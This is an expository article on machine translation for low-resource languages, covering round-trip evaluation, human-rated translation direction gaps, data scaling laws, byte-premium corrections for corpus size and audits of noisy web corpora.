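In a round-trip test, a system translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the two English texts. The test needs no reference translation, and the judge doesn't have to know the small language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent each text through four languages in a row before returning it to English. The South American chain, for example, runs from English through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani and back to English. They tested 22 systems on eight such chains, using 200 English texts that included academic abstracts, slang, and passages whose meaning depends on politeness or implication. Each system produced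 1,600 final texts.

The judge, the language model Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts points for errors as in MQM. A critical error, such as an invented passage, loses 25 points. Totals can fall below zero, and the study's pass mark is 80.

| Chains | Gemini-3-Flash, mean score | Best other system | Gemini-3-Flash, texts passing | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 91.0 | 88.9 | 97.0% | 89.8% |
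| Medium-resource | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Low-resource | 75.4 | 43.7 | 59.2% | 32.0% |

The low-resource row averages two chains that differ greatly in difficulty. Gemini-3-Flash passed on 78.5% of texts in the African chain (Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic) but only 40.0% in the South American one. Gemma 4 31B without thinking passed on 60.0% and 4.0%, respectively. The "low-resource" category therefore includes both languages for which a good system is nearly ready and languages for which a good system produces almost nothing usable.

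These pass rates are lower than the rate for a single translation would be, because errors accumulate over five translations. Four of the five translations in the South American chain are into or out of Quechua or Guarani. If the step from English to Portuguese never failed and the other four failed equally often and independently, Gemini-3-Flash's 40% would mean that each of the four succeeds about 80% of the time, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The real steps surely differ in difficulty, but we can't tell from the chain's result which of them went wrong.

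Another problem biases the result in the opposite direction. The same system translates into Quechua and back, so it may recover the meaning from text that a Quechua speaker would find ungrammatical or full of Spanish words. To address this old objection, Skorobogat and colleagues tested 60 more sentences built around idioms, ambiguous words and misleading syntax. The systems ranked nearly the same as on the main test (a correlation of 0.95), and inspection showed that the stronger models tended to keep awkward wording in the final translation instead of repairing it. These results make the ranking more trustworthy, but establishing that the Quechua itself was good would take Quechua readers.

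The main evidence for the method is a correlation of 0.94 with LMArena, a site where users vote on the answers of competing models. The test covered six model configurations and used single round trips through seven major languages, such as German and Japanese. With six items, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent configurations. The match is good, but it was not tested on Amharic or Guarani.

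### Reading a language and writing it

Alastruey and colleagues measured the two directions separately for Omnilingual MT, using three test sets. The largest is the Gospel of John, aligned verse by verse in 1,560 languages (counting a language written in two scripts twice). Its language is often old and formal, and other systems may well have trained on it. FLORES+ has ordinary text but covers far fewer languages, and BOUQuET, which the team built, covers 275. The BOUQuET translators received the surrounding paragraph and notes on the speakers, register and tone, because a translator can't choose the right pronoun or verb form from an English "you" alone.

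The team's main claim is that the number of languages models "understand sufficiently well" has doubled, from about 200 to over 400. People rated a sample of translations into English on a variant of the five-point XSTS scale. The team fitted a curve that predicts these ratings from MetricX scores and applied it to the Gospel translations. A language counts if its predicted average rating exceeds 2.5, which roughly means that most sentences keep their core meaning.

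| What the count requires | Direction | Earlier systems | Omnilingual MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating of at least 3.5 ("good") | Into English | about 130 | about 130 |
| Predicted rating above 2.5 ("passable") | Into English | 221 | 440 |
| Output better than near-random | Out of English | 300–400 | about 1,200 |

The first two rows compare Omnilingual MT with NLLB-200, and the third compares it with all the earlier systems the team tested. The doubling was entirely at the "passable" level, while the number of languages that a model can translate from well has hardly changed since NLLB-200 came out in 2022. Most of the languages in the count had no human rater, so their ratings are extrapolated.

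The table lists 1,200 languages for writing and 440 for reading, but this doesn't show that the model writes more languages than it reads, because the two counts use very different standards. "Better than near-random" only means that the output resembles the target more than chance would explain, and the authors say that none of their automatic metrics can judge grammar or naturalness in such languages. They also had to correct the scores for output in the wrong language, which all the models tended to produce.

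The human ratings are better evidence on direction. Annotators scored 57 translation directions on the same five-point scale. They compared versions of the decoder-only Omnilingual model with whichever earlier open system had done best on automatic metrics. Languages with at least a million sentence pairs count as well-resourced here.

| Direction | Number rated | Best earlier open system | Omnilingual MT |
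|---|---|---|---|
| Between well-resourced languages | 16 | 3.45 | 4.03 |
| From a low- to a well-resourced language | 15 | 2.69 | 3.26 |
| From a well- to a low-resource language | 18 | 1.61 | 2.99 |
| Between low-resource languages | 8 | 2.66 | 2.96 |

The earlier systems scored more than a point lower when translating into low-resource languages than out of them, which is the difference between a useless translation and a partly useful one. Omnilingual MT reduced that gap to about a quarter of a point. However, the groups contain different languages, which must affect the averages. The earlier systems did much better between two low-resource languages than from a well-resourced language into a low-resource one, and this would otherwise be hard to explain. The comparison also leaves out the strongest commercial models. Some directions failed with every system, including Hausa into Central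 Kanuri and Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

A separate automatic test on BOUQuET supports this. The team paired each language with English and with a major language of its region, such as Spanish for Basque. Translating out of a language was often harder when the target was the regional language than when it was English. Changing the source language made much less difference. The team warns that its metrics may not treat all target languages alike.

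The size of the gap also depends on which languages a test includes. On BOUQuET, the 8-billion-parameter Omnilingual model scored 65.1 on chrF++ when translating into English from high-resource languages, and 27.6 from languages with between 1,000 and 40,000 sentence pairs. On FLORES+, it scored 64.6 and 48.3 for the same two groups. FLORES+ has far fewer of the smallest languages, so results from FLORES+ alone overstate how well machine translation serves the world's languages.

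### Four kinds of language in one table

None of these figures separates the effect of scarce data from that of complex words. A simple first look would compare scores from a single evaluation for four languages: Turkish or Finnish (agglutinative, much data), isiZulu (agglutinative, less data), Vietnamese (analytic, much data) and Yoruba (analytic, little data). WMT24++ includes the first three kinds of language but not Yoruba. The round-trip chains come fairly close to this comparison if Swahili, a relative of isiZulu, and Quechua replace isiZulu. The round-trip scores are the percentages of texts that passed.

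| Case | Chain | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much data, agglutinative | Bulgarian, Greek, **Turkish**, Persian | 98.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| Much data, agglutinative | Icelandic, Swedish, **Finnish**, Lithuanian | 95.5 | 61.5 | 87.0 |
| Less data, agglutinative | **Swahili**, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Less data, agglutinative | Portuguese, **Quechua**, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
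| Much data, analytic | Chinese, Thai, **Vietnamese**, Tagalog | 93.0 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Little data, analytic | no such chain | – | – | – |

Among the agglutinative languages, all three systems do worse on the chains with less data, usually by a wide margin. Word structure has no consistent effect. Among languages with plenty of data, Gemma 4 31B did better on the Vietnamese chain than on the Turkish and Finnish ones, while Qwen3.5-397B did worse. Gemini-3-Flash is so close to 100% on all three chains that a moderate effect would not show.

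The empty row matters most, because results for a language like Yoruba would show whether simple word structure makes up for having little text. Some indirect evidence suggests that it doesn't. Alastruey and colleagues picked 20 languages that their model translated badly on BOUQuET, and these included Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and Shan, which are all analytic, as well as agglutinative Bantu languages such as Luganda and Umbundu. The poor human ratings for Fongbe are consistent with this.

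A full table would still not prove what causes the gap. Each score here is for a chain of four languages, and Finnish may have had little to do with Gemma's 61.5% when Icelandic and Lithuanian were in the same chain. Single-language scores would solve that problem, but four of them would be too few to test an explanation based on data and word structure. Such an explanation has four adjustable numbers, for the starting level, the effect of data, the effect of word structure and the effect of the two together, so it will fit any four scores exactly, whether or not it is true. Turkish and Yoruba also differ in script conventions, in the kinds of text people publish and in how many closely related languages have large corpora, and any of these differences could produce the same four scores.

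## Counting the training data

More training text usually produces better translation, and some languages have thousands of times more text than others. To find out how much of the quality gap this difference explains, researchers need a curve relating quality to quantity and a way of counting text that is comparable across languages. They have a fairly good curve, but the usual counts, in words, tokens or bytes, are not comparable. A simple conversion removes most of the error from byte counts.

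### Where neural systems lost to older ones

Until neural networks replaced them around 2016, the leading translation systems were phrase-based. They collected short matching phrases from a parallel corpus, counted how often each pair occurred, and assembled new translations from these phrases. A separate language model, trained on text in the target language, favoured the most fluent arrangement.

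Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two kinds of system on the same English–Spanish data, with 385.7 million English words. They trained both on 1/1024 of the corpus, doubling the amount each time until they used all of it, and tested them on news stories.

| Share of the corpus | English words | Neural (BLEU) | Phrase-based (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
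| 1/1024 | 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 1/16 | 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| All | 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The two curves crossed at about 15 million words. The neural system trained on the smallest sample turned "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent Spanish that means "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination", which has nothing to do with the source. With 6 million words, the output was about a "Syrian strategy" to counter the re-election, and with 12 million the translation was correct.

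A phrase-based system can use a phrase pair that it has seen once. A neural network starts with random parameters and has to learn the vocabulary, the grammar and the correspondence between the languages from the same few examples. Once it has enough examples, it improves faster than the phrase-based system. Over the first six doublings of the corpus, the neural system gained about 4 BLEU points per doubling and the phrase-based system 1.4. Over the last four, the neural system gained about 1.4 points per doubling and the phrase-based system about 0.9.

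### How far tuning moved the crossing point

Many people read this result as a law about neural translation. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that it was largely a result of using settings designed for big corpora on small ones. (They put the 2017 crossing point at 100 million words instead of 15 million, perhaps because they compared the neural system with a stronger phrase-based one that had an extra language model of 2 billion words.)

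They took 159,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks, about 3.2 million English words, and halved the set five times until 5,000 pairs and 100,000 words remained. Then they changed the neural system step by step.

| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, 2017-style settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + newer architecture and training methods | 7.2 | 31.9 |
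| + vocabulary cut from about 14,000 tokens to 2,000 | 12.1 | not tested |
| + smaller training batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + heavier dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| + other tuning | 16.6 | 32.8 |
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and here also random input words, so that the network can't just memorise its few examples. The smaller vocabulary helps because in a vocabulary of 14,000 tokens, most occur only a few times in 100,000 words, too rarely for the network to learn how to use them.

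The tuned neural system beat the phrase-based one at every size tested, so the amount of data at which neural systems pull ahead had fallen from millions of words to below 100,000. At the smallest size it led by less than one point, and its score of 16.6 is still poor. The ranking was the same for Korean–English with about 90,000 sentence pairs. The tuned neural system scored 10.4, the phrase-based one 6.6 and the untuned neural one 2.9.

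The tuning in the last row raised the score on the small corpus and lowered it on the large one. A developer who uses one vocabulary size and one set of training settings for every language is therefore likely to favour some languages, even without differences in word structure. The 35,000 Fon sentence pairs counted in 2021 fall within the range where these choices decided whether a system worked at all. But tuning didn't make up for a lack of data, since the same tuned settings scored almost twice as high with 3.2 million words as with 100,000.

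### Why the curve is roughly logarithmic

Koehn and Knowles mention an older finding that each doubling of a phrase-based system's training data adds about the same number of BLEU points. BLEU therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the data size, and word frequencies may explain why. In most texts the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on, a pattern known as Zipf's law.

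Suppose a language has a million word forms whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, and a system learns each word once it has seen it a fixed number of times. Doubling the corpus then doubles the number of words learned. The 10,000 most common words make up about 68% of running text, and the 20,000 most common about 73%. Going from 160,000 words to 320,000 raises the share from 87% to 92%. Each doubling adds about 5 percentage points, but the first takes 10,000 new words and the later one 160,000. The gains must eventually shrink because the share cannot exceed 100%. This is only a sketch, since real systems also learn grammar and guess at unseen words.

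Researchers who train large language models describe the curve with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs of different sizes. The standard form is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the average training penalty on text the model has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no increase in model size or data can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other symbols are fitted constants. Doubling D multiplies the last term by 2^(−β), so each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining loss due to lack of data. The gain per doubling is almost constant over a modest range of D but shrinks over a long one.

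### What a doubling buys Swahili and English

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published test of these laws across languages. It reports 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters on MADLAD-400, a web corpus in more than 400 languages, and adjusts the loss so that the choice of vocabulary does not distort comparisons. For models trained on a single language, the fitted data term is e^5.51 / D^0.26 for Swahili and e^8.25 / D^0.41 for English.

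| Language | Tokens in the corpus | Data term | Data term after doubling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 770 million | 1.21 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.0075 |

Doubling the data lowers the loss about 27 times as much for Swahili as for English, though the published constants are rounded, so the true ratio could be from about 20 to 35. Doubling takes 770 million new tokens for Swahili and 2.8 trillion for English. Adding 770 million tokens to the English data would lower the English loss by about 0.000003.

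Most of this difference comes from how much data the two languages already have. If all six languages with fitted laws had 7.9 billion tokens, as Hindi does, doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.08 for English, 0.09 for French, 0.10 for Hindi, 0.11 for Swahili and 0.12 for Russian. Only Chinese differs much, at 0.24. Longpre and colleagues describe the fitted curves as nearly parallel.

This is evidence that more data helps in much the same way in languages with quite different grammars, but the evidence has weak points. The Swahili figure is extrapolated to ten times the text in the corpus. The fitted E for Swahili is 0.00, which would mean a perfect model could predict Swahili without error, so the fit can't have separated E from the data term properly. The loss also measures how well a model predicts text in one language, which is only part of translating into it. The six languages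 include no extreme case such as Inuktitut.

### Repeated text and borrowed text

The number of tokens a model trains on in a language can differ from the number in the corpus, because training may use only part of the text or repeat it. Longpre and colleagues trained their multilingual models on a trillion tokens each, with 5% in English and 1.42% in each of about fifty other languages. French and Hindi therefore got 14.2 billion tokens each, which was 4% of the available French text, without repeating any, and nearly twice the whole Hindi corpus. Swahili got 0.72% of the tokens, so the models went through its corpus about nine times.

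Repeated text teaches less than new text. To allow for this, the *ATLAS* law replaces D with an effective amount of data. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on D of them, counting repeats, then for D greater than U

effective data = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how fast repeats lose their value. With λ = 1, chosen here only for illustration, nine passes over the Swahili corpus would count as just under two. The fitted curves for Hindi and Swahili do bend away from the straight line at the far end, where the repeats pile up.

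*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found the same problem in models that activate only some of their parts for each token. Its best law predicted the loss to within about 0.04 on configurations similar to those it was fitted to, but missed by about 0.32 on a larger model. The worst errors were for languages whose training tokens far exceeded their unique text.

A model's performance in one language also depends on its training text in other languages. When Longpre and colleagues predicted the loss of multilingual models from the number of tokens in the target language alone, the R² was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Adding the tokens of all other languages raised it to 0.98. They estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages while keeping quality the same needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, or 32% fewer per language.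 *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also predicts each language's loss from how much the other languages in the training mixture help it, and reports a good fit for English, French, German and Korean.

These studies are of language models, but *A Large-Scale Study of Machine Translation in the Turkic Languages* (2021) trained separate translation systems for 26 language pairs. The rows below are for systems translating into Turkish, all tested on 500 to 800 sentences from one news collection, so their BLEU scores are roughly comparable.

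| Source language | Training pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English | 39.9 million | 19.9 |
| Russian | 16.8 million | 8.8 |
| Azerbaijani | 634,000 | 11.5 |
| Uzbek | 161,000 | 1.7 |

Translation generally improves with more training data, but two languages with about the same number of sentence pairs can still get very different scores. A system translating Azerbaijani into English scored 12.1 with 784,000 pairs, while one for Kyrgyz scored 4.3 with 733,000. Azerbaijani, a close relative of Turkish, also did better than Russian despite having one twenty-sixth as much data.

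### How text is spread across languages

Most public collections of multilingual text start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) filtered almost 100 snapshots of the archive into 20 terabytes of non-English text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Six languages (Russian, Mandarin, German, Japanese, Spanish and French) make up about two thirds of the text. Only 203 combinations have at least 10,000 documents.

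The least-represented languages have even less data in *GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024), a smaller collection built to cover minority languages. *GlotCC* lists 1,275 combinations of language and script, of which 12 hold 85% of the documents. Another 926 have fewer than 100 documents each, and the median is 14.

The number of languages in such a collection depends partly on the software that identifies them. OSCAR, an older collection, used an identifier that recognizes 176 languages, and it has 132 languages with 100 documents or more. *GlotCC* used an identifier with more than 2,000 labels and has 349 such languages, although it is much smaller overall. Text in a language that the identifier doesn't recognize is either discarded or labelled as another language. An earlier release of HPLT, a European project, had the same limitation because its identifier covered 193 languages.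 *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's newest release, which includes both parallel and monolingual text.

EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates that there are about 11.5 trillion English words in the collection that *FineWeb2* was designed to complement. *FineWeb2* has 589 billion words of Russian, one twentieth of the English total, and 570 million words of Swahili, one twenty-thousandth of it. The Swahili data would have to double about 14 times to match the English. All these counts depend on language labels, which are often wrong for small languages.

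### Speakers and text

The amount of web text in a language, like the amount of parallel text, is not proportional to its number of speakers. In August 2026 the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* plotted the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in it. English has nearly half of all addresses, but 19% of the world's people speak it, according to another World Bank report. Languages of low- and middle-income countries have few addresses, even some with hundreds of millions of speakers. Web addresses are a crude measure because a one-line page counts as much as a page containing a whole book, but correcting for page length would not make the counts proportional to the number of speakers.

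Languages with similar structure can differ just as sharply in how much data they have. The Turkic study lists 10 million speakers of Uyghur and 5.2 million of Tatar, but Tatar had 237,000 Wikipedia articles and Uyghur had 4,900. The article counts exaggerate the difference because volunteers can generate short articles automatically, but the study's parallel corpus is also larger for Tatar, with 1.8 million sentences compared with 343,000 for Uyghur.

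Income, schooling, government policy and the history of a language's writing all affect how much people publish in it. Some Turkic languages used the Perso-Arabic script until the 1920s, then Latin, then Cyrillic from the 1930s, and Latin again after the 1990s. Even if a library holds a century of books, a program can't simply add them to the modern corpus, because converting old spellings into new ones involves guesswork, especially for loanwords.

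Speaker counts also vary by source. EleutherAI warns that one of its sources tends to count only first-language speakers, while another often includes second-language speakers. The difference is large for Swahili, which many people learn as a second language.

### The same content in words, tokens and bytes

Giving every language the same number of words or tokens does not treat them equally, because the same content can take more words in one language than in another. Turkish needs only one word for "in our houses", and the Nunavut debates run to roughly 20 million words in English but 11 million in Inuktitut. In scripts such as Thai and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words, the word count depends on the program that splits the text. For many of the languages in *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues had to use programs made for related languages.

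Token counts depend on the vocabulary. A vocabulary built mostly from English splits text in other languages into more tokens, so a billion tokens of Burmese may contain much less content than a billion tokens of English.

Bytes have the advantage that they don't depend on a program's idea of a word. Nearly all web text uses an encoding called UTF-8, which stores an unaccented Latin letter in one byte and characters of other scripts in two to four. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define the byte premium of a language as

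byte premium = bytes of a text in that language / bytes of the same text in English

Researchers have used translated texts to calculate how many bytes a text takes up relative to its English equivalent in 1,155 languages. The ratio for Burmese is 5.10, so a Burmese text takes up about five times as much space as the same text in English. For Georgian it is 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds as much content as 230 megabytes of English. Chinese characters take several bytes each, as Burmese and Georgian letters do, but a Chinese text needs fewer of them.

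To convert a corpus, divide its size by the premium. The word counts and sizes below come from *FineWeb2*.

| Language | Words | Size | Byte premium | Equivalent in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 20.3 billion | 143.0 GB | 1.06 | 135 GB |
| Hindi | 11.2 billion | 121.0 GB | 2.37 | 51 GB |
| Catalan | 8.3 billion | 40.4 GB | 1.09 | 37 GB |
| Bengali | 6.2 billion | 87.0 GB | 2.43 | 36 GB |
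| Icelandic | 1.7 billion | 10.3 GB | 1.15 | 8.9 GB |
| Georgian | 1.4 billion | 25.2 GB | 4.34 | 5.8 GB |
| Swahili | 0.57 billion | 3.1 GB | 1.07 | 2.9 GB |
| Burmese | 0.85 billion | 12.4 GB | 5.10 | 2.4 GB |

In raw bytes, Burmese has 20% more text than Icelandic. After conversion, Icelandic has 3.7 times as much as Burmese. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers and Burmese has 30 million, so Icelandic has more than 200 times as much text per speaker. Bengali, with more than 200 million speakers, goes from having twice as much text as Catalan to having slightly less.

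Arnett and colleagues tested whether the converted sizes predict the performance of ten multilingual language models better than the raw sizes do. The converted sizes predicted it better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) and the tests covered only 22 languages, so the case for converting rests mainly on the reasoning behind it.

Some of the published premiums also look wrong. Irish has a premium of 1.97 and its close relative Scottish Gaelic 0.99, though both use the Latin alphabet. The most likely explanation is badly matched sentences in the automatically collected corpus used to calculate the premiums. Anyone with a clean translated text can recalculate them. A short text is enough, because premiums from 100 lines per language pair correlated closely with those from the full corpus (0.955).

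### When the developer does not publish its data mix

Companies rarely say how much text in each language they trained on. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that even the makers of leading open models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral have not released their training data.

Public web corpora are the usual substitute, since developers draw on much the same web. They indicate how much text exists, which limits what a developer could have used, but not how often the developer sampled it. Longpre and colleagues report that 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were not English. If that 8% had the same mix of languages as *FineWeb2*, Swahili would have supplied about 12 of every million training tokens. In the multilingual models trained for *ATLAS*, it supplied about 7,200 per million. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't easily tell which kind of mix its developer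 chose.

The shape of the curve makes even rough estimates useful. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of four is off by two doublings. That is enough to reverse the order of Burmese and Icelandic, but it barely affects a comparison between Swahili and English, which are 14 doublings apart. It therefore makes sense to sort languages into bands, each about ten times larger than the one below, and to draw no conclusions from differences within a band.

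A public tokeniser is another clue to how much of a language the training data contained. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a sample of the training text, so if the tokeniser breaks most words of a language into single characters, the sample probably contained little of that language. A public body buying a translation system can also ask the developer for three figures per language: the unique text in bytes, the share of training tokens, and the number of times the model trained on the same text. The developer can supply all three without releasing the text.

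## Checking the quality of the training data

The size of a corpus is a poor measure of its value unless the text matches its label. It usually does for large languages, but people who open the files for small languages often find web-shop menus, pairs of unrelated sentences, text in other languages, and old, uncorrected machine translation. Some of this text only makes the corpus bigger, and some of it makes translation worse.

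### How bad text gets into a corpus

A language identifier compares the letter sequences in a text with samples of each language on its list and outputs the closest match, so it labels text in an unlisted language as one of the listed ones. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) found that much of the text labelled Shona in mC4, a web collection in 101 languages, was Kinyarwanda, and that much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

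Even when a language identifier covers a rare language, the text it labels as that language may be mostly something else. Suppose a crawl contains a billion lines of English and 10,000 lines of Lingala, and the identifier mistakes one English line in 10,000 for Lingala. Even this low error rate adds 100,000 lines of English to the 10,000 of Lingala, so 91% of the Lingala corpus is English. A network trained on such a corpus may produce output in the wrong language, as many of the models that Alastruey and colleagues tested did.

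In parallel text, the software must also identify which sentences are translations of each other. A common tool is LASER, a network that converts a sentence in any of its languages into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. But sentences with the same form and different facts also get similar lists. Kreutzer and colleagues found an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK paired with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Wikipedia is a common source of such pairs because its articles on the same subject in different languages are often not translations of each other. A translation network trained on these pairs could write fluent sentences with the wrong name, date or number, and a reader who doesn't know the source language would have no reason to suspect an error. Kreutzer and colleagues warn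 of this but did not test for it.

Boilerplate is text such as menus, copyright notices and "Reference number: 13634". The translations may be correct, but they contain almost no grammar and appear on thousands of pages. A line that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times in training unless someone removes the duplicates. A system trained on a lot of boilerplate will probably translate button labels better than paragraphs.

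Religious text can be a poor source of training data even when each sentence pair is an excellent translation. The Bible is a common source of sentence pairs for small languages because it exists in hundreds of languages, but Kocmi (2019) points out in *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* that its subject and style are very particular. The Fon pairs from Jehovah's Witnesses have the same limits. This causes problems when the system translates other kinds of text. If "save" appears in the training text only in the sense of saving souls, the system may use the same verb for saving a file or a patient. Counting translation errors won't reveal this, so an auditor has to record the kind of text separately.

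### The audit of 205 corpora

Before 2021, developers mostly judged web corpora by training a system on a few well-resourced languages and checking its score. Kreutzer and colleagues instead recruited 51 volunteers, who together had good knowledge of about 70 languages, to read samples of the text. The samples were 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language or paired corpora in five large public collections. Volunteers sorted each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. Those who didn't know a language used dictionaries and web searches, and everyone was told to be forgiving, so the reported shares of correct text are closer to upper limits than to typical values.

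| Collection | Languages audited | Correct, each language counted equally | Correct, weighted by size | Languages under 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (parallel) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| WikiMatrix (parallel) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| ParaCrawl 7.1 (parallel) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| mC4 (monolingual) | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |
| OSCAR (monolingual) | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |

Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no correct lines in the sample. In WikiMatrix, which comes from Wikipedia, the main fault was misalignment, which affected 68% of pairs. In CCAligned, 31% of lines contained no natural language and 29% were wrong translations.

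The two columns of percentages explain why these problems went unnoticed for so long. In mC4, 63% of sentences are in the eight largest languages, and the data for those languages is nearly perfect. The audit concentrated on the smallest corpora, so the equal-weight averages overstate how bad the collections are as a whole. Large corpora can also be poor. The Javanese and Tagalog parts of CCAligned each had more than a million sentences, but only 5% and 13% of their samples were correct.

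Kreutzer and colleagues then compared their results with the scores of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct text and 0.66 with the amount of data. Its correlation with the estimated number of correct sentences, which is the share multiplied by the amount, was 0.73. With so few languages, the increase from 0.66 to 0.73 could be chance, but it makes sense to count only the text that a system can learn from.

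These collections are now several years old, and newer ones have fixed some of the faults. Language identifiers that cover more languages, such as *GlotCC*'s, mislabel far fewer languages as a neighbouring one. However, misidentified English lines can still outnumber the real text in a rare language, and a longer list adds more labels that those lines can wrongly receive. Filtering has improved parallel collections. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) judged only 23% of 200 German–English sentence pairs from a raw 2016 release of ParaCrawl acceptable, while the filtered version in the table averaged 76% over 21 language pairs, most of them smaller. But in *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) still describe the large open repositories for African languages as noisy and full of duplicates, with sentences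 from public test sets mixed in.

### Adding and removing noise on purpose

To find out which faults matter, Khayrallah and Koehn added one kind of bad text at a time to a clean German–English corpus of about 83 million words and word-like units per language. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English when there was as much bad text as clean text.

| Added text | Neural | Phrase-based |
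|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Randomly misaligned pairs | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| English side in random word order | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| French in place of English | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| German copied in place of English | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Raw web crawl | 17.3 | 25.2 |

The neural system still performed surprisingly well when half the sentence pairs in its training corpus were nonsense, but even a small share of untranslated copies severely damaged its translations. Adding copies equal to 5% of the clean corpus cut the score to 17.6. At 20%, the score was 5.6, and 60% of the output sentences were identical to the German input.

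The likely reason is that nothing in the source sentence of a misaligned pair predicts the target, so the network can learn little from such pairs except what English looks like. But copying is a simple rule that works perfectly on every copied pair. Once the network has written the first few German words of a sentence, the rule makes each following word almost certain, so software that searches for the most probable whole sentence will tend to prefer the copy. Khayrallah and Koehn cite other work in which copies appeared more often in the output than in the training data, and in which a wider search made this worse.

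Copies may also explain most of the damage from the raw crawl. Khayrallah and Koehn checked a sample by hand and found that 4% of the pairs were untranslated, and the score with the crawl (17.3) is close to the score with 5% copies (17.6). But the 4% is based on eight pairs, and another 10% of the pairs had German on both sides without being copies.

Rikters (2018), in *Impact of Corpora Quality on Neural Machine Translation*, used simple rules to remove suspect sentence pairs from existing corpora. The rules deleted duplicates, pairs with identical source and target sentences, lines made mostly of symbols, repeated words, sentences aligned with several different translations, and text that a language identifier classified as the wrong language. They removed 85% of the English–Estonian part of ParaCrawl but only 5% to 6% of the European Parliament proceedings. Rikters then trained translation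 systems on the full and the filtered data.

| Language | Data left after filtering | BLEU change, from English | BLEU change, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 46.5% | +0.35 | +0.07 |
| Finnish | 82.7% | −0.43 | −0.21 |
| Latvian | 35.9% | +1.60 | +0.25 |

Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, since each comes from a single training run. The clearest result is that Rikters could remove more than half the Estonian data without making the translations worse. The Latvian gain is larger, and much of it may come from deleting duplicates, which made up 64% of the largest Latvian corpus. There was little to gain for Finnish because most of its data was already clean.

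The two studies found different effects from copied sentences. By Rikters's counts, source and target were identical in about 11% of the sentence pairs in the unfiltered Estonian training set. Khayrallah and Koehn's system collapsed at that share, but the Estonian system lost almost no quality. Perhaps the Estonian copies were mainly names, codes and page headers or footers, whereas Khayrallah and Koehn copied whole sentences like those in their test. Rikters also used a newer network design. The share of copies alone doesn't predict the harm, and removing them is easy.

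### Machine translation collected as human writing

Free online translation dates from 1997, so its output has had decades to accumulate on the web. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of this text there is. They joined sentence pairs from Common Crawl into groups with the same meaning, which gave 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. People rarely pay to have one sentence translated into ten languages, so a large group suggests machine translation. On average, a translated sentence belonged to a group of 4.0 languages in the ten best-resourced languages and 8.6 in the ten least-resourced.

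Groups with more languages also had worse translations. Pairs from two-language groups averaged 74.5 on a learned metric that needs no reference translation, while pairs from groups of eight or more languages averaged 68.3. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share classed as conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% in the smallest groups to 40.1% in the largest. Searches for 100 of these sentences led mostly to shallow advice articles, probably published to earn advertising money.

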